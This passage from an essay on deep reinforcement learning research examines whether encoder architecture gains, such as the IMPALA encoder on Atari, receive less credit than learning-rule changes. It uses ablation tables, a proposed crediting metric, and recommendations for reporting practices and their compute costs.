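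| Hessel and colleagues | Six changes to DQN | Encoder, but not head or optimiser | None clear from the dueling head | 2.8 times for everything together |
| Espeholt and colleagues, Atari | Encoder and agent | Each in turn | 2.1 times | 1.7 times for the whole agent |
| Obando-Ceron and Castro, small tasks | Rainbow's parts; network size | Each in turn | Little beyond a moderate size | Positive overall, mixed by part |
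| Bjorck and colleagues | Heads | Encoder and learning rule | 141 points, or 30 with other baselines | Not measured |
| *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* | Loss | Agent otherwise unchanged | Not measured | Significant with many joints |
| *Beyond The Rainbow* | Encoder; all other additions | Each in turn, with one combination missing | 2.4 times | 1.2 times for all other additions |
| Kooi and colleagues, PQN | Encoder | Learning rule and settings | 1.8 times | Not measured |
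| Shah and colleagues | Actor, updates, critic size | One component at a time in most tests | More consistent runs with a larger critic | Large, but depends on the action distribution |

On full Atari games, successful encoder changes multiplied scores by 1.8 to 2.4, and changes to learning rules multiplied them by 1.2 to 2.8. These ranges overlap and mix medians with interquartile means, so the table doesn't support a general claim that either kind of change matters more. It does show that encoder changes can contribute more than small refinements.

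The encoder gains are all measured against much the same baseline, a network of three convolutional layers, so we can't multiply them together. We can roughly multiply the learning-rule gains, because BTR builds on Rainbow and Rainbow builds on DQN. Multiplying 2.8 by 1.2 gives about 3.4, more than any encoder gain. This product is crude because the studies used different games and measures, and both factors include changes outside the learning rule. But it shows how a comparison of single papers can favour encoders, while a comparison of the whole period favours learning rules.

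The comparison also favours encoders because they had received less attention. By 2024, researchers had spent years improving DQN's learning rule, while many agents still used its 2015 encoder. The first good replacement for a neglected part will often bring a larger gain than one more refinement to a part that has already been improved many times.

Researchers mostly publish changes that worked, so the table has few failed encoders or learning rules. The failures we know about appeared as controls in papers on something else. Kooi and colleagues tested the IMPALA encoder as a comparison for Hadamax and found that it lowered most of PQN's scores. Bjorck and colleagues reported the failure of large heads because they had a remedy to propose. A researcher who picks an encoder at random from the literature should therefore expect a gain of less than a factor of two.

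The choice of tasks can favour either architecture or learning rules. Most Atari games favour gains from encoders because they give frequent rewards and fill the screen with small moving objects. The median score across games also barely reflects the few games where exploration is the obstacle. Tasks that supply joint positions or a grid of labelled objects favour learning rules, since they don't need an image encoder.

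## Why architecture gains receive less credit

In 2022, Parker-Holder and colleagues wrote that researchers had paid "very little attention" to network design in reinforcement learning, and attributed many of the field's advances to better objective functions. Yet four years earlier, the IMPALA encoder had doubled the median Atari score. This suggests that architecture gets less credit than it deserves, but that is only an impression, and checking it requires a testable version of the claim.

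### A test for under-crediting

A kind of change is under-credited if its share of attention is smaller than its share of the measured gain. Factorial comparisons and ablations measure its share of the gain, and abstracts, citations or method names could indicate its share of attention.

For abstracts, take $n$ papers whose experiments separate the effects of architecture and learning rule. Let $g_i$ be architecture's share of the logarithmic gain in paper $i$, and let $a_i$ be its share of the statements in the abstract that explain the gain. The average difference is

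$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - g_i).$$

Architecture is under-credited when $D$ is clearly negative and over-credited when it is clearly positive. None of the seven sentences in the IMPALA abstract mentions the deep encoder, so $a$ is 0. The encoder contributed 59% of the gain on Atari, so $D$ is −0.59. On DMLab-30 it contributed between 17% and 31%, so $D$ is between −0.31 and −0.17.

Citation counts alone can't measure how much credit the IMPALA encoder receives, because people cite the IMPALA paper for different things. *V-Simba* (2026), for example, takes only the encoder. Someone would have to read a sample of citing sentences and sort them by whether they refer to the encoder, V-trace, the distributed system or just the scores. If about 30% of 200 randomly chosen sentences referred to the encoder, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points.

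Counting words like "algorithm" and "architecture" wouldn't work either, because Korkmaz uses both words for the dueling network, and so do Castro and colleagues. The people doing the sorting have to go by what changed in the agent, whatever the writer called it.

The results recorded so far give a rough threshold for judging whether encoders are under-credited across Atari as a whole. Successful encoder changes multiplied scores by 1.8 to 2.4, and the changes from DQN through Rainbow to BTR, excluding BTR's encoder, multiplied them by about 3.4. Encoders therefore account for between 32% and 42% of the combined logarithmic gain. If far fewer than a third of the statements explaining Atari progress credit encoders, encoders are probably under-credited.

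Neglect is different from under-crediting. If few people work on encoders, there are few encoder gains to credit, so encoders' share of the gains and their share of the credit fall together. Parker-Holder and colleagues' remark is about how much research people do on architecture, so it is evidence of neglect but doesn't show that anyone credited an encoder's gain to something else.

The published evidence on misplaced credit consists mostly of individual cases. A proper count would have to leave out many papers, because $g_i$ cannot be worked out from a paper that only compares a complete new agent with older ones. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, a major machine learning conference, and found that 91% of those with experiments evaluated performance. They point out that such an evaluation can show that an algorithm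 worked well, but not why.

### Gains that go by the agent's name

IMPALA stands for "Importance Weighted Actor-Learner Architecture", where "architecture" means the arrangement of machines that play and learn. Espeholt and colleagues credit this system and V-trace in both the abstract and the conclusion. They mention deeper networks in the introduction, but as something their agent makes better use of. They never named the encoder, which other researchers now call "IMPALA-CNN", after the agent.

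Even a paper about encoders can credit an architecture gain to algorithms. Kooi and colleagues begin by attributing progress on Atari mainly to algorithmic innovations, citing two works, one of which is the BBF paper. Their review of related work describes BBF as a widened IMPALA encoder. The citation isn't wrong, because BBF also changed the training procedure, but a reader who relies on it will count the wider encoder as part of an algorithmic gain.

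### Comparisons with older networks

Researchers often compare a new agent with the published scores of older ones, which saves a lot of compute. If the new agent also has a newer network, its lead includes whatever the network added.

Espeholt and colleagues list the published median score of Reactor, another actor-critic agent, beside their own Atari results. Reactor scored 187%, while IMPALA scored 191.8% with the deep encoder and 93.2% with the shallow one. We can't tell from these scores which learning rule is better, because the comparison doesn't include Reactor with IMPALA's encoder. A reader who saw just the two best scores would conclude that IMPALA was a slightly better agent, without learning that it beat Reactor only with the deep encoder.

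Kooi and colleagues also took their scores for Double DQN, C51 and Rainbow from the original papers, and all three agents use DQN's convolutional layers. At 200 million frames, their new agent beats Rainbow but plain PQN is still behind it, so the new encoder was necessary for the lead. They add that the published scores are generally higher than those from public reimplementations, so using them probably didn't inflate the lead.

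Copied scores can also hide other differences. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that two popular software libraries end an episode by default when the player loses a life, and two others don't. Researchers may not notice these defaults, and could easily mistake the resulting difference in scores for an effect of the encoder or the learning rule.

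### The network as background

Most papers on learning rules use a standard network and say little about it. Parker-Holder and colleagues list the usual choices as two or three dense layers for joint positions, and the Nature CNN or the IMPALA encoder for images. Bjorck and colleagues say this habit treats networks as "black-box function approximators".

Once everyone uses the same network, researchers stop mentioning it when they describe an agent. A table in Castro and colleagues' Dopamine paper compares the software's default settings with those of four published agents. It covers seven settings, including sticky actions and how often the target network changes, but not the network architecture. Yet Dopamine's version of Rainbow leaves out the original's dueling head and noisy layers. The text explains this clearly, but someone who checked only the table would think the two versions had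 the same network.

### Architecture as a hyperparameter

Researchers also tend to treat architecture as a hyperparameter. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a textbook, lists network architecture with the learning rate, reward scale and discount factor as things to tune before comparing algorithms. Castro writes that an agent's performance often depends more on hyperparameter settings than on the algorithm's mathematical properties, and Castro's first example includes the choice of network.

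Treating the network as a hyperparameter makes sense for a fair comparison of learning rules, because a badly chosen network can make a good baseline perform poorly. But it also makes a gain from the network look like a gain from tuning. People expect a new loss to have a name and an explanation, whereas a better hyperparameter value usually goes into an appendix.

*An Integrated Approach to Neural Architecture Search for Deep Q-Networks* (2025) argues against treating architecture as a "static hyperparameter". It describes a DQN agent that changes its own network during training, guided by its performance. This agent outperformed both agents with fixed networks and one that changed its network at random. The comparison with the random agent shows that change alone doesn't explain the gain.

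Architecture can also get credit that belongs to the learning rule. *V-Simba* crosses four network designs with two learning rules, SAC and DDPG, and keeps most hyperparameters the same. This kind of comparison assigns credit properly, but *V-Simba* lets each design keep its own "architecture-specific" settings, including whether the agent uses clipped double Q-learning. That method computes the target from the lower of two critics' estimates, so it is part of the learning rule. If two designs differ in this setting, some of the score difference credited to the network may come from the learning rule.

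### What reviewers reward

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) is the best-known account of misplaced credit in machine learning. Lipton and Steinhardt argue that peer review favours technical novelty, so researchers emphasise complicated models and mathematics even if the improvement came from data preprocessing, tuning or a simple change to the optimiser. Many papers also propose several changes without the ablations that would show which of them mattered.

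Lipton recalls that early in his PhD, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing how reviewing works, not defending it. Lipton and Steinhardt's example of an unnecessary theorem comes from the paper that introduced Adam, the optimiser that later improved DQN so much. Adam was useful in practice, but the paper also included a convergence proof for a simpler kind of problem, and others later found the proof to be wrong.

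If reviewers do favour mathematics, learning rules have an advantage, because it is easier to prove things about them. The IMPALA paper, for example, spends several pages deriving V-trace and proving that it converges, but describes its deep encoder with a diagram and a parameter count.

But this is the weakest of the explanations. Lipton and Steinhardt say they are speculating about causes, and some of what they describe would favour architecture. For example, they suspect that inexperienced reviewers are more likely to demand new architectures. In their main example, researchers had credited language-modelling results to complex new networks when the credit belonged to tuning. After another team tuned all the models properly, an LSTM barely changed since 1997 performed best.

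Reviewers in reinforcement learning sometimes ask about architecture as well. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares learning rules for two-player games using one network design. It added an experiment on other designs after a reviewer asked about them.

### Good reasons for giving architecture less attention

Holding the network fixed lets researchers compare learning rules. If every paper on a new loss also introduced a new encoder, we would know much less about losses. Castro and colleagues make a similar case for Dopamine's default settings, which they chose for consistency across agents rather than for the best performance. But a ranking of learning rules found with one network may not hold for another. The ranking changed when researchers swapped network sizes between MPO, SAC and AWR.

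Espeholt and colleagues also reported the encoder's effect openly. They published all four Atari combinations and wrote that the deep network scored higher "irrespective of the reinforcement learning algorithm used". The abstract doesn't mention this effect, and there were reasons for that too. Abstracts usually cover what is new, and in 2018 V-trace was new while residual networks were already standard in image classification. The main aim was also to train one agent on many tasks quickly, and a deeper encoder slows training. A fair test should therefore compare an abstract with the gains it claims, including speed. By that standard, the IMPALA abstract still omits the encoder's contribution to the scores, but −0.59 exaggerates the problem.

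Neglecting architecture was also partly reasonable, because larger networks often failed before researchers learned how to stabilise them. Some studies still find little gain from changing the architecture. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026) first tuned an agent's algorithm, reward and training opponents until it scored around 35% against an expert, then retrained it with other networks using the same recipe. None beat the original result. The best two, a convolutional network and a network designed for unordered inputs, scored 31.1% and 30.4%. An agent with an LSTM scored 24.3%, compared with 19.2% for a matched agent without one, but this was still well below the original. However, the test put the new networks at a disadvantage, because the recipe had been tuned for the old one.

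### When architecture gets too much credit

Since 2023, several prominent papers have focused mainly on network architecture. They include the work on mixtures of experts, Impoola, Hadamax and *V-Simba*, whose subtitle refers to unleashing "the architectural potential" of reinforcement learning. We can't tell from these examples how common such papers have become, but the claim that architecture is neglected may be out of date, even if it was fair in 2022.

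Architecture papers can claim too much credit if the new network uses more compute. The experiment that the reviewer asked for in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* is a clear example. The original agent played Go on a 9 × 9 board with one network that had two outputs, one for choosing moves and one for judging them. The alternative used two separate networks, which doubled the computation. These are the win rates:

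| Comparison | One shared network | Two separate networks | Lead of the separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both after 400 million simulator evaluations | 80% | 85% | +5 points |
| Equal compute (800 million against 400 million) | 89% | 85% | −4 points |

The shared network performs better at equal compute, but a paper that reported only the top row could present separate networks as an architectural improvement. Whether Hadamax counts as an improvement is also open to question, since it needs fewer frames but far more arithmetic to reach a given score.

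Credit can also go to the wrong part of a network. Mixtures of experts did improve performance, but follow-up work traced most of the gain to how the encoder's output was passed to the next layer. The original paper would have passed the test above because it credited architecture, and the gain did come from architecture. The test needs finer categories to detect this kind of mistake.

### Reporting practices and their costs

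Some remedies need extra training runs, but the easiest need only a few extra words. Espeholt and colleagues could have added to their abstract that the deeper encoder doubled the median Atari score with either agent. Researchers who cite the paper can name the part they mean, such as the IMPALA encoder or V-trace.

| Practice | Problem it addresses | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name the encoder beside the agent in tables, abstracts and citations | Gains that go by the agent's name | A few words |
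| List the network and every environment setting on both sides | Differences hidden in defaults | A longer appendix |
| Report frames, running time and arithmetic | Credit for added compute | Little, if logged during training |
| Run the agent that the new one modifies, in the same code | Comparisons with copied scores | One more set of runs |
| Run the old encoder with the new rule, and the new encoder with the old rule | Gains that nobody can divide | Two more sets of runs |

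The compute needed for the last practice depends heavily on the agent. At PQN's speed, five seeds on 57 games for 200 million frames take about 475 GPU-hours with the original encoder and about 1,070 with Hadamax. Two mixed pairings would take around 1,500 GPU-hours if both learning rules ran that fast, or about 135 on just the five Atari-5 games. With an older agent that takes 34,200 GPU-hours for each full set of runs, the two pairings would take 68,400, which is more compute than most university groups can get.

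More seeds would make the shares more precise, but the compute needed rises quickly. Jordan and colleagues estimate that experiments with the usual one to five seeds would need at least 20 to 50 times more compute to give reliable error ranges. They based this on comparing the average scores of eight algorithms on up to 14 classic tasks. The estimate may be too high for encoders on Atari, where the gains are large and there are many games. About ten runs per game were enough for the interquartile mean on Atari 100K.

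Jordan and colleagues also suggest running small controlled experiments to find out why a method works, which takes less compute. About 35% of the papers in their survey included one. A good example is the small maze experiment that isolated the effect of a dueling network and showed when it helps, without any Atari runs. Such experiments can identify a cause, but they can't measure how much of the gain on a full benchmark comes from it.

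Castro recommends analyzing results for each game instead of relying on a single average, and tuning on different games from those used for the final comparison. The per-game analysis requires no extra runs, but setting aside games for tuning leaves fewer for the final comparison.

Reviewers can help by asking, as Lipton and Steinhardt suggest, whether they would have accepted a paper if the authors had done a worse job. A paper that reports one simple idea that works and two that don't should do better than one that combines all three, reports the same gain and never tests them separately, though at present the second paper can look more impressive.

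Strict rules would delay some important work. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of AlexNet, whose designers introduced several techniques without ablations. Some of these techniques turned out to be unnecessary, but the improvement was so large, and the experiments took so much computation, that waiting for ablations may not have been worth it. A team in that position can publish the combined gain, state that it hasn't measured each technique's contribution, and release the code so that others can test the remaining combinations.
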